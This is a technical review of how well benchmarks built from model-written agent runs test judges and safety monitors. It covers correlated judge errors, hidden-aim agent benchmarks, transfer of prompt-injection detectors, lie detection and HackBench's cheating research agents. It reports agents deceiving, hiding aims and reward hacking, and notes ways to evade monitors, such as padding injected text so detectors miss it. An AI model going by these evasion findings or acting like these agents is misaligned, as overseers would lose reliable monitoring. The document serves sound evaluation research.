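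$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{b}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

If $r = 0.6$ (a value chosen only for illustration) and a single model has a typical bias of 5 points, five models reduce the typical bias to 4.1 points, and a thousand reduce it to 3.9. If the biases were independent, five models would reduce it to 2.2. At $r = 0.6$, five models are equivalent to $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.6) \approx 1.5$ independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$.

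Even this may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the biases average to zero over all the models a builder might have picked. If every model writes neater runs than real agents produce, the average bias isn't zero, and mixing models doesn't reduce it.

A shared bias is also hard to notice. The measure of generator advantage compares a model with reference evaluators, so anything that helps them all equally cancels out. Suppose every model miscounts the refund window in the same way, so every judge passes late refunds in runs that were meant to be clean and is marked correct. All the scores are then too high, but no judge has an advantage over the others, and swapping the generator changes nothing. The error can be found only with a check from outside the pool, such as a program that contains the shop's actual rule or a person who knows it.

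### Mistakes in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options also tempt people.

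Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often in their mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the first set, agreement was 5.5 points higher when one of the two models was one standard deviation more accurate, and 2.2 points higher when both came from the same company. In the second set, the company mattered more than accuracy. When one model's answers were used as the answer key, weaker models scored higher than their true accuracy, because they made some of the same mistakes as the model that supplied the key.

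Raw agreement can mislead, as two accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

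Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B.

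Later work uses such correlations to estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

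In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two answers. Three frontier models from different companies were right 92% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

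| Models | Task | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Picking the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine judges from seven families | Comparing two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Picking the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
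| The same three | Picking the better answer, safety data | 0.60 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2, by the formula above | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

These numbers describe lost information. As Hossain and colleagues point out, they don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The table shows that approval by three frontier models is only slightly stronger evidence than approval by one, and choosing validators from different companies may not help. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07, so a panel of eleven models of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the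 three frontier models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

Models differ on some tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that models give to the same texts. In one comparison, two frontier models correlated at only 0.61, so mixing them would average out some of their differences. On other tasks, adding models has changed very little. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of what models believe about 300 writing systems, originally used only Claude. The project expanded to four models to test whether the errors were peculiar to Claude. All four were biased in the same direction on the same features, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

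None of these studies measures $r$ for models that write trajectories. Their figures apply fairly directly to validators and judges, which also choose among a few verdicts, and much less directly to generators and injectors.

### The same ideas from different models

Inventing a fault is an open-ended task, closer to creative writing than to answering exam questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and compared the embeddings of their answers. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble of models may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

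Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will resemble each other because they share a topic and a format. Even pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but nobody has compared the remaining effect with answers written by people.

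Different models can still converge strongly on a single idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and changing the prompt made the answers more diverse.

A benchmark builder can run the same test on faults by asking several models how a refund agent might go wrong, without giving them a list of faults to choose from. If they all name a skipped eligibility check first, using four models to inject faults will produce few kinds of fault that one model would not.

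### One company's models as writer and checker

Shared errors do more damage when models also check the data. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can foresee misconduct. It has 1,000 paired trajectories, in which an agent does a task either honestly or with a hidden aim. In one example, a university admissions agent publishes criteria and adjusts their weights to favour candidates connected to particular staff, while appearing to follow the rules. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

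In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5-mini wrote both versions of each run, and the version it was writing determined the label. GPT-4o, from the same company, then scored whether each step looked innocent on its own and whether it served the hidden aim. The paper treats these scores as evidence of quality.

People also read 40 runs in each of five domains. They agreed moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.464, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more with GPT-5-mini's labels, at 0.624, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the labels are valid.

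That evidence is weaker than it seems. If two annotators each match the labels 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they match each other only 68% of the time, so careful but fallible readers should agree more with the labels than with each other. The team also dropped annotators whose F1 score against the labels was below 0.3, which raised the agreement with the labels. The result does suggest that people can usually identify the intended story in what GPT-5-mini wrote, but it doesn't show whether a real agent with a hidden aim would act the same way.

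A labeller from another company might not have helped, because Gemma 3 27B's labels would have been almost identical to GPT-5-mini's. On complete runs, which include the openly unethical steps, GPT-5-mini scored 0.995 averaged over the five domains, Gemma 0.99 and Qwen3-8B 0.98, while people scored 0.83. The models may have read more carefully than the paid annotators, but the scores would look the same if models from three companies shared one idea of what counts as unethical.

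Models that generated the test data may also have an advantage on it. Given only the first 40% of the visible steps, GPT-5-mini had an average F1 score of 0.82 and GPT-4o 0.79. No other model in that comparison beat 0.667, the score for calling every run unethical. But GPT-4o scored lower (0.61) when it saw all the visible steps, so a difference in how the team ran the tests could also be responsible. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges the circularity and says it could make the task look easier or harder than it is.

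### Keeping a model's own sources out of its feedback

One way to break such a circle is to keep a model from ever judging material derived from its training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Frontiers* on search agents that generate their own training data. A proposer model writes questions and answers from source documents. A solver model trains on them, and its results on new questions determine the proposer's reward. If the proposer misreads a document, the solver can learn the error and later repeat it, and the repetition counts as success.

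After training, GPT-6 Astra checked the saved answers against the documents. In the first round, the solver agreed with a wrong answer key in at most 0.4% of cases. By the third round, the rate had risen to 6.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.8% for one with 9 billion.

Chen and colleagues then split the documents into two groups, trained an additional solver on each, and had each of these solvers score only questions from the other group. To isolate the effect, they had differently trained solvers answer the same 3,000 saved questions.

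| Solver that gives the feedback | False agreement, 4B model | False agreement, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| The usual solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| A solver trained on the other group of documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Using a second model did not help by itself, and splitting the questions at random helped little because questions from the same document ended up in both halves. When the questions were split by document throughout training, accuracy on seven established question-answering tests rose by more than 8 points at both sizes, so the benefit was not limited to GPT-6 Astra's verdicts.

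In that full training loop, however, false agreement fell only to 3.0% and 3.7%, and 15% to 18% of the answer keys were still wrong. Chen and colleagues note that the solvers can still share errors from their original training, from overlapping web pages and from related documents. The audit has a similar limit, because any mistake that GPT-6 Astra shares with the solver counts as a correct answer.

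For agent data, the method would group all runs that come from the same policy document, worked example or injector prompt. A validator trained on runs from one group would then check only runs from the others. This would stop it from approving errors it had learned from its training group, but not errors that it and every other model had learned from the web.

### Limits set by the builder

Some biases would remain even if the models had no errors in common, because the builder's design determines what they write.

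A dataset contains only faults that somebody listed. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, generated 4,800 failed runs by telling an agent, at one step, to commit a particular kind of error. The kinds came from the list of failure types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. If a list covers a share $q$ of real failures, and a judge finds a share $d_1$ of the listed faults and $d_2$ of the others, its real detection rate is

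$$q\,d_1 + (1-q)\,d_2.$$

The benchmark measures only $d_1$. With $q = 0.7$, $d_1 = 90\%$ and $d_2 = 30\%$, the judge would find 72% of real failures. Switching to a different injector that works from the same list would still leave $q$ and $d_2$ unknown.

Generated runs also tend to be short and tidy. *PreAct-Bench* runs have 5 to 10 steps by design, and one of the sets by Feng and colleagues averages 8.5 steps per run. Real agents retry commands, follow dead ends and collect tool output they never use. Successful coding runs in *VERSE* were typically more than ten times as long. Length alone affects how useful a monitor is. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of each other, raises a false alarm on 8% of clean eight-step runs and 63% of clean 100-step runs.

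Planted misbehaviour usually follows an instruction rather than arising from the agent's situation. A real support agent might skip the eligibility check because it reads the policy sentence "kettles are eligible for refunds" as applying to the customer's order. A judge can find that sentence in the record, and it will cause the same mistake in the next kettle refund. In a planted version, the cause is a line in a prompt that the judge never sees. The fault may then be harder to find, because nothing leads up to it, or easier, because it is out of character for the agent. A builder can get closer to a real cause by planting the misleading policy text and letting the agent make the mistake without being instructed to.

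### Where the fault occurs

Which method looks best can depend on the position of the fault. Feng and colleagues show this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of answers instead of one. Here, the set is a series of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

One version keeps only the opening of a run. A language model estimates how likely each step is to be the error. For each of $n$ labelled runs, the method adds up these estimates from the first step to the true error and divides by the length of the run. The threshold is the $\lceil 0.8(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ results, which is the 80th smallest for 99 labelled runs. In a new run, the method keeps the longest opening whose total, calculated the same way, stays within the threshold. A second version works backwards and keeps the end of the run.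 A third keeps only the steps that both of the others would keep, which usually lie in the middle.

The 80% guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A developer who sets the threshold on generated runs therefore has a guarantee only for runs generated the same way.

The failures in Who&When arose naturally, and their decisive errors tend to fall early. Feng and colleagues chose the faulty step at random in their generated runs on maths problems. For one of the two problem sets, they also drew samples with mostly early, middle or late errors. The table shows how much of a run could be discarded at the 80% level for each version (higher is better), with GPT-4o-mini estimating the likelihoods.

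| Test data | Keeps the opening | Keeps the middle | Keeps the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| Generated, mostly early errors | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| Generated, mostly middle errors | 43% | 62% | 36% |
| Generated, mostly late errors | 21% | 42% | 64% |
| Generated, random positions | 28% | 29% | 19% |

A benchmark with mostly late errors would rank the method in the third column first, although it ranks last on the natural failures. Random error positions are not neutral either, since they produce a near tie between two methods that differ clearly on Who&When.

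The judge's skill explains little of this. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o-mini picked the faulty step 11.0% of the time, slightly less often than guessing would (11.8%). When most errors came early, the version that keeps the opening did well despite discarding about 64% of each run, because it kept the part where most errors were.

Bias in the position of errors is at least easy to correct. A builder with a few hundred real failures can estimate what share of errors falls in each third of a run and weight the generated runs to match. Weighting also works for run length if the generated data contains some long runs, but it can't add a kind of fault that the data lacks.

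### Rankings and specific failures

Many uses of model-written trajectories don't require an unbiased score. A developer choosing between two judges, for example, needs only the difference in their accuracy. If a shared bias adds 6 points to every judge's measured accuracy, each score is too high, but the differences between judges are unchanged.

A bias in the generated data distorts a comparison between methods when it helps one more than another. This is a particular danger when a method is both trained and tested on generated data. For example, a detector trained on generated runs may have learned how models portray a dishonest agent, while a hand-written rule checker has not. Comparing the two on more generated runs would then favour the detector, whichever model wrote the runs.

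Controlled data provides stronger evidence when it exposes a specific failure. The Qwen3Guard safety models had average F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.26 on *PreAct-Bench*, where people reached 0.91 from the same partial runs. These guard models miss warning signs that people can see, however artificial the stories are. On identical runs, the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering missed 52% of the unethical ones, while the version that answers directly missed 27%. The paper's analysis of the reasoning suggests that Qwen models often judged each step separately or accepted anything that looked like a formal procedure. A developer can check a monitor for both problems without assuming that the percentages apply to real agents.

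A developer can learn less from a good result than from a bad one, because the test runs may be short, the fault may be one that everyone already tests for, and the judge may share the generator's assumptions.

Controlled data can also predict how methods rank on natural failures when it matches those failures in a relevant property, such as where in the run the errors occur. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the three methods ranked in the same order on the generated runs with mostly early errors as on Who&When, although the tasks and agents were different. Choosing that sample over the other two required knowing where natural errors occur, and that information came from hand-labelled runs.

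## How results carry over to real agent runs

A company that wants to test a judge on model-written refund runs can check whether the runs look real to a reader, whether they statistically match its own logs, and whether the judge that does best on them also does best on the logs. The last check determines whether the benchmark is useful, because the company can still choose the wrong judge using natural-sounding runs, or the right one using crude runs. It is also the hardest check to do because it requires labelled real runs.

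### How real the runs look

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models on 1,000 generated runs that average nine turns. Three graduate students who work on agent safety each rated the realism of 50 runs from 1 (clearly unrealistic) to 5 (realistic), and the average was 4.09. The users' requests scored lowest of the four aspects rated, at 4.02, probably because generated users tend to put all the background into one message, while real users write less at a time.

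The study reports no ratings of real runs, so there is no baseline for the 4.09 score. Real logs might have scored 4.8, or 3.5 if the raters found their half-finished sentences implausible. Li, Luo and colleagues warn against assuming that the data has the same distribution as deployed agents' runs.

A blind comparison avoids this problem. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) supplemented customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a public benchmark, with synthetic ones to test a program that selects tools for an agent. They told three reviewers that a person had written exactly one conversation in each pair. Excluding pairs answered "not sure", the reviewers picked the synthetic one in 40 of 59 pairs (67.8%).

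The reviewers noticed a difference between the two kinds of conversation but misread what it meant. If the conversations were indistinguishable, the reviewers would pick the synthetic one about half the time. With 59 independent decisions, the 95% interval for the rate at which they picked it runs from about 55% to 78%. Reversing their choices would identify the synthetic conversation 67.8% of the time. According to Kher and colleagues, their synthetic users write short, casual messages with one clear request, whereas the τ²-bench conversations often contain long lists of requests and stock phrases from the assistant.

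Kher and colleagues took the supposedly human conversations from leaderboard runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5 and others, so the test compared two kinds of model-written text. The reviewers also could not see which tools the agent called, so the test covered only the language, and an agent that pays a refund before checking eligibility could easily pass.

### Whether the numbers match

Statistical comparison can include the tool calls. SynAE, the framework by Wang, Maddi and colleagues, takes a real and a synthetic dataset and measures three properties.

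*Validity* is the share of synthetic samples whose tool calls or final output accomplish the task. A language model judges this unless the user supplies a rule.

*Fidelity* is similarity to the real data. For tool use, one measure is the total variation distance between the shares of calls that go to each tool $f$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f |p(f) - q(f)|.$$

If lookups, refunds and replies make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the real calls and 40%, 40% and 20% of the synthetic ones, the distance is 0.1. This measure ignores order, so it can be zero even if real agents always call check_eligibility before issue_refund and synthetic agents always call it afterwards. SynAE therefore also compares how often each tool follows another. For text, it measures precision, the share of synthetic samples that lie close to a real one, and recall, the share of real samples that lie close to a synthetic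 one.

*Diversity* does not require real data. Its main measure is the Vendi score, which works like a count of distinct samples. A program computes the similarity of every pair among $m$ samples, puts the values into a matrix, divides the matrix by $m$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

which is 1 if all samples are identical and $m$ if no two have anything in common.

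Wang, Maddi and colleagues damaged datasets in known ways to see which metrics would change. When they filled a dataset with copies of one sample, precision stayed near perfect while recall for the outputs fell. When they masked words in the instructions and had a model fill the gaps, diversity rose while fidelity fell. They concluded that no single metric is enough. A builder who checked only precision would miss the copies, and one who checked only diversity would mistake the masking damage for an improvement.

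Repairing a dataset can also improve one property but worsen another. In a case study, Wang, Maddi and colleagues removed most of the examples of some tourist attractions from a dataset and then tried to restore its variety. Swapping keywords, such as "art" for "sporting", raised diversity from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because a request for sporting attractions might still get a reply about museums. Generating new samples with GPT-4o-mini gave a diversity of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99.

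For its last group of measures, which comes closest to what a benchmark user needs to know, SynAE runs several agents on both datasets. It reports the average difference in their success rates and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. On the masked data, the agents' ranking for tool calls stayed largely the same even though the patterns of tool use had changed. However, SynAE tested only three agents, with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three agents would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and agents of such different sizes are easy to rank.

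Builders of a benchmark that tests judges should compute fidelity separately for faulty and clean runs. A synthetic dataset can match the real data's overall mix of short and long runs even if all its long runs are faulty. Judges could then use length to guess whether a run is faulty, a cue that the real data lacks.

### Hijack detectors on a second benchmark

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests whether detectors trained on AgentDrift's generated runs also work on runs from AgentDojo. In the AgentDojo runs, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in a simulated environment. Real agents took the actions, but the companies and customers are fictional. The test set has 2,294 runs in which a prompt injection succeeded and 392 without an attack.

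The table gives rank accuracy, the probability that a detector scores a random hijacked run above a random harmless one.

| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour statistics, such as run length | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour statistics and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour statistics and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
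| Step embeddings, modelled on DriftNet | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 (no training) | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 (no training) | – |

No detector trained on AgentDrift beat chance on AgentDojo. Most of them could learn the task from AgentDojo's own runs (last column), so the task was possible. DriftNet's code is not public, so the DriftNet-style detector is a reimplementation, but its result makes it doubtful that the original would work outside AgentDrift.

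AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It was the worst or second-worst detector on AgentDrift, depending on the model used, but by far the best on AgentDojo among detectors that had seen no AgentDojo data. A team that chose its detector by the AgentDrift scores would have chosen one that fails on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck's AgentDojo result may be somewhat inflated, because Meta, which developed the prompt, had evaluated it on AgentDojo.

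A near-perfect score can mean little because the word-frequency detector can rely on cues specific to each dataset. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary runs but only 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no run without an attack, so part of the success in the last column comes from those phrases.

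Length is another such cue. AgentDrift's hijacked runs tend to have shorter tool results than harmless ones, and the simpler detectors relied on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the share of attacks found by the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. An attacker could also lengthen the injected text, although nobody tested whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. In AgentDojo, by contrast, the hijacked runs have slightly longer tool results than the harmless ones.

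Abbasi and colleagues can't tell which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure, because the tools, the attacks, the source of the runs and the definition of a successful attack all changed at once. Transfer between two benchmarks of real agent runs might have failed just as badly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data.

A detector trained on calls to `lookup_order` may not recognise the same tool when another shop names it `fetch_purchase`. Abbasi and colleagues isolated this effect within AgentDrift by hiding a growing share of tool names at test time. The score of the detector that reads the sequence of tools fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the one that uses only behaviour statistics stayed at 0.830. The second detector overtook the first at some point as the share of calls to familiar tools dropped from 78% to 48%.

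The cause was partly a technical flaw. The sequence detector has a special input for unknown tools, but no training run contained one, so the detector never learned to use that input. Replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training raised its score with all names hidden from 0.674 to 0.794, without lowering its score when all the tools were familiar. Its false-alarm rate with all names hidden had been 74%. After the change, the rate stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many names were hidden.

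### Signals that do transfer

Training on synthetic runs can still improve a model's safety judgments on other data. Li, Luo and colleagues generated 2,000 additional runs with ATBench's pipeline and used them to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to judge safety. Its accuracy on R-Judge, an older benchmark of agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. R-Judge has 564 cases, which gives this 6.6-point gain a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

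Li, Luo and colleagues conclude that their pipeline captures patterns that generalise to real runs. They describe R-Judge as real, but it is a curated benchmark rather than the full record of a deployed agent. The small model may also have learned mainly how to apply the words "safe" and "unsafe" to a whole run, and it could have learned that from cruder data. Training a second model on 2,000 runs from another source would have tested that explanation.

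Good training data isn't necessarily good test data. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on R-Judge and 69.0% on ATBench. AgentDoG, a guard model trained on agent runs, scored 91.8% and 64.0%, so it ranked above GPT-5.2 on R-Judge but below it on ATBench. However, AgentDoG's lead on R-Judge is only about six cases, so the reversal is weak evidence against ATBench.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found a limit to what monitors can gain from synthetic runs. What monitors learned from these runs transferred to other test environments, but further tuning on them led to overfitting. A developer can watch for this by testing a few intermediate versions of a monitor on runs from another source and stopping the tuning when their scores no longer rise.

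Research on detecting lies gives mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes *FIBS*, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they include a knowing falsehood. The paper calls the dataset largely artificial, and 76% of it comes from adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. The paper uses *FIBS* to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *SynthDeception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that these probes can beat monitors based on frontier models that see only an agent's actions. The tests took place in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two environments built to evaluate such monitors. The comparison shows that the training transferred, but not that artificial data is better than other data, because the probes could read activations that the monitors couldn't.

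SynthDeception is a fully synthetic dataset of agent scenarios in several domains. FAR.AI trains new probes on it, then tests them on deception and sabotage. It also uses the dataset to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. In that test, as in earlier ones, both the training and test data are synthetic, though the two sets of scenarios were made in different ways.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a sharp loss of accuracy in lie detection when the cause of the lying changed. In tests on 31 models that lied because of a prompt, four kinds of detector did better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. Every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on these models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of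 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

A detector trained on runs in which an injector instructs the agent to misbehave may likewise miss an agent that misbehaves without being instructed to.

### Natural and inserted hacks in HackBench

A direct check would score the same monitors on natural and inserted faults from similar runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which could be used for this. It consists of 169 runs in which an AI research agent gets a good score by cheating, for instance by adding test data to the training set. In 41 runs the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 a model inserted the hack.

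Li, Jin and colleagues needed the inserted hacks because agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and the natural hacks fell into only a few types. GLM-5.2 added the commands for a hack to an existing run and then changed any later terminal output that the hack would have affected. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 audited the edited runs, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed. The median run has 264 commands, and typically one of them belongs to the hack.

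The monitors had to name the exact commands. Claude Opus 5 had the best average F1 score, 64.9, and GLM-5.2 the worst, 32.3. The main results combine runs with inserted hacks and runs with natural ones, and they mostly reflect the inserted hacks, which make up 76% of the total. An average of 64.9 could mean about 65 on both kinds, or 70 on the inserted hacks and 49 on the natural ones.

Scoring the two groups separately would be easy and worth doing, although only a large difference would be detectable. If a monitor's F1 has a standard deviation of 40 points across runs, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. Separate scores would also show whether GLM-5.2 has a generator advantage on the hacks it inserted.

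Even the natural hacks are a selected group. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the agents' runs for candidates, which people then checked, so hacks it could not detect are missing. It is also one of the monitors, so its score on the natural hacks may be too high. Since every run in HackBench contains a hack, the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor flags a run without one.

The following table lists what each study used as its target.

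| Method or data being checked | Target | What the target is |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo | Recorded agent runs in a simulated environment |
| A judge trained on ATBench-style runs | R-Judge | A curated benchmark, described as real records |
| Monitors tuned on synthetic runs | Other agent environments | Test environments |
| Probes trained on FIBS | SHADE-Arena and BashArena | Test environments |
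| Detectors of prompted lies | 13 models trained to lie | Models made for the experiment |
| Monitors of research agents | HackBench's 41 natural hacks | Unprompted cheating on research tasks in a sandbox |
| SynAE's measures | Three public benchmarks | Stand-ins for a company's own data |

With the possible exception of R-Judge, none of these targets records agents at work for actual customers.

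### When faults are rare

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of faulty runs than real traffic does, so a detector whose alarms are mostly right on a benchmark can raise mostly false alarms in use, even if the benchmark's runs are perfectly realistic. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test runs, and no evaluation varied that share.

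Let $\pi$ be the share of faulty runs, $d$ the share of them that a monitor detects, and $a$ the share of clean runs on which it raises a false alarm. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are correct, is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

For a monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, 10,000 runs produce the following alarms.

| Share of faulty runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
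|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. In the 1% row, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half its alarms to be correct.

The rarity of faults can also change which monitor is better. Suppose a second monitor detects only 70% of faults but raises false alarms on 0.5% of clean runs. On a balanced benchmark, it is 84.8% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the first monitor. If 1% of runs are faulty, its precision is 58.6%, almost four times that of the first monitor. The team reading the alarms might well prefer it, unless missing a fault has serious consequences.

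Abbasi and colleagues did this calculation for an attack rate of 2%. The AgentDrift detector that combines behaviour and tool counts would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one, despite its rank accuracy of 0.879. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck would have a precision of 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (95% interval 20% to 59%). On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be only 5.4%.

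Precision also depends on the mix of clean runs. The combined detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all AgentDrift's harmless look-alikes. A test builder who adds difficult clean runs therefore needs to report false alarms separately for each kind, so that users can estimate precision for the mix they expect in their own traffic.

### Checking a benchmark against a small real sample

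A company can check a synthetic benchmark with a few hundred labelled runs of its own, but a simple random sample would contain too few faulty runs. If 1% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 300 contains about three.

The company can instead run all the candidate judges on, say, 10,000 logged runs. Suppose 600 of them are flagged by at least one judge. People then label a random 300 of the flagged runs and a random 300 of the other 9,400, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Models should not supply these labels, since they make many of the same errors as the judges. Each labelled run from the flagged group represents two runs, and each from the unflagged group represents about 31. With those weights, the company can estimate every judge's false-alarm rate and precision on its own traffic.

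Detection rates are harder to estimate. Suppose the 300 flagged runs in the sample contain 40 faults, which implies about 80 among all 600 flagged runs. If the 300 unflagged runs in the sample contain none, the true fault rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 1%, which would mean every judge missed 94 faults. The judges together could therefore have found anywhere from 46% to 100% of the faults. Customer complaints and financial audits can reveal some of the faults they missed.

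The ranking of judges by detection rate is easier to establish, because faults that every judge misses lower all the rates by the same factor. The company can therefore compare that ranking with the one on the synthetic benchmark. For $n$ judges without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between judge $i$'s two ranks. If six judges keep their places except for two swaps between neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.89. The company should do the same for false alarms, since a benchmark may rank the judges well on one measure and badly on the other. It also needs the average gap between synthetic and real scores, which a rank correlation does not show.

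Each of these figures needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. A program draws a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the labelled real runs and another from the synthetic ones, recalculates the figures, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each figure form its interval. Runs of the same task tend to be similar, so the program should draw whole tasks instead of single runs, as Abbasi and colleagues did for AgentDojo. An interval for $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 would mean that the real sample is too small to tell whether the benchmark works.

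A low $\rho$ may be due to noise in the real sample rather than a fault in the benchmark. To check, the company can split the real runs into two random halves and measure how well the judges' rankings on the two halves agree. If the halves agree no better than the real and synthetic data do, the sample provides no evidence against the benchmark.

When faults are rare, uncertainty about a judge's false-alarm rate has a large effect on its estimated precision. If a judge flags 5% of 400 randomly chosen clean runs, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 2.9% to 7.1%. If it detects 90% of faulty runs and 1% of all runs are faulty, its precision could be from 11% to 24%.

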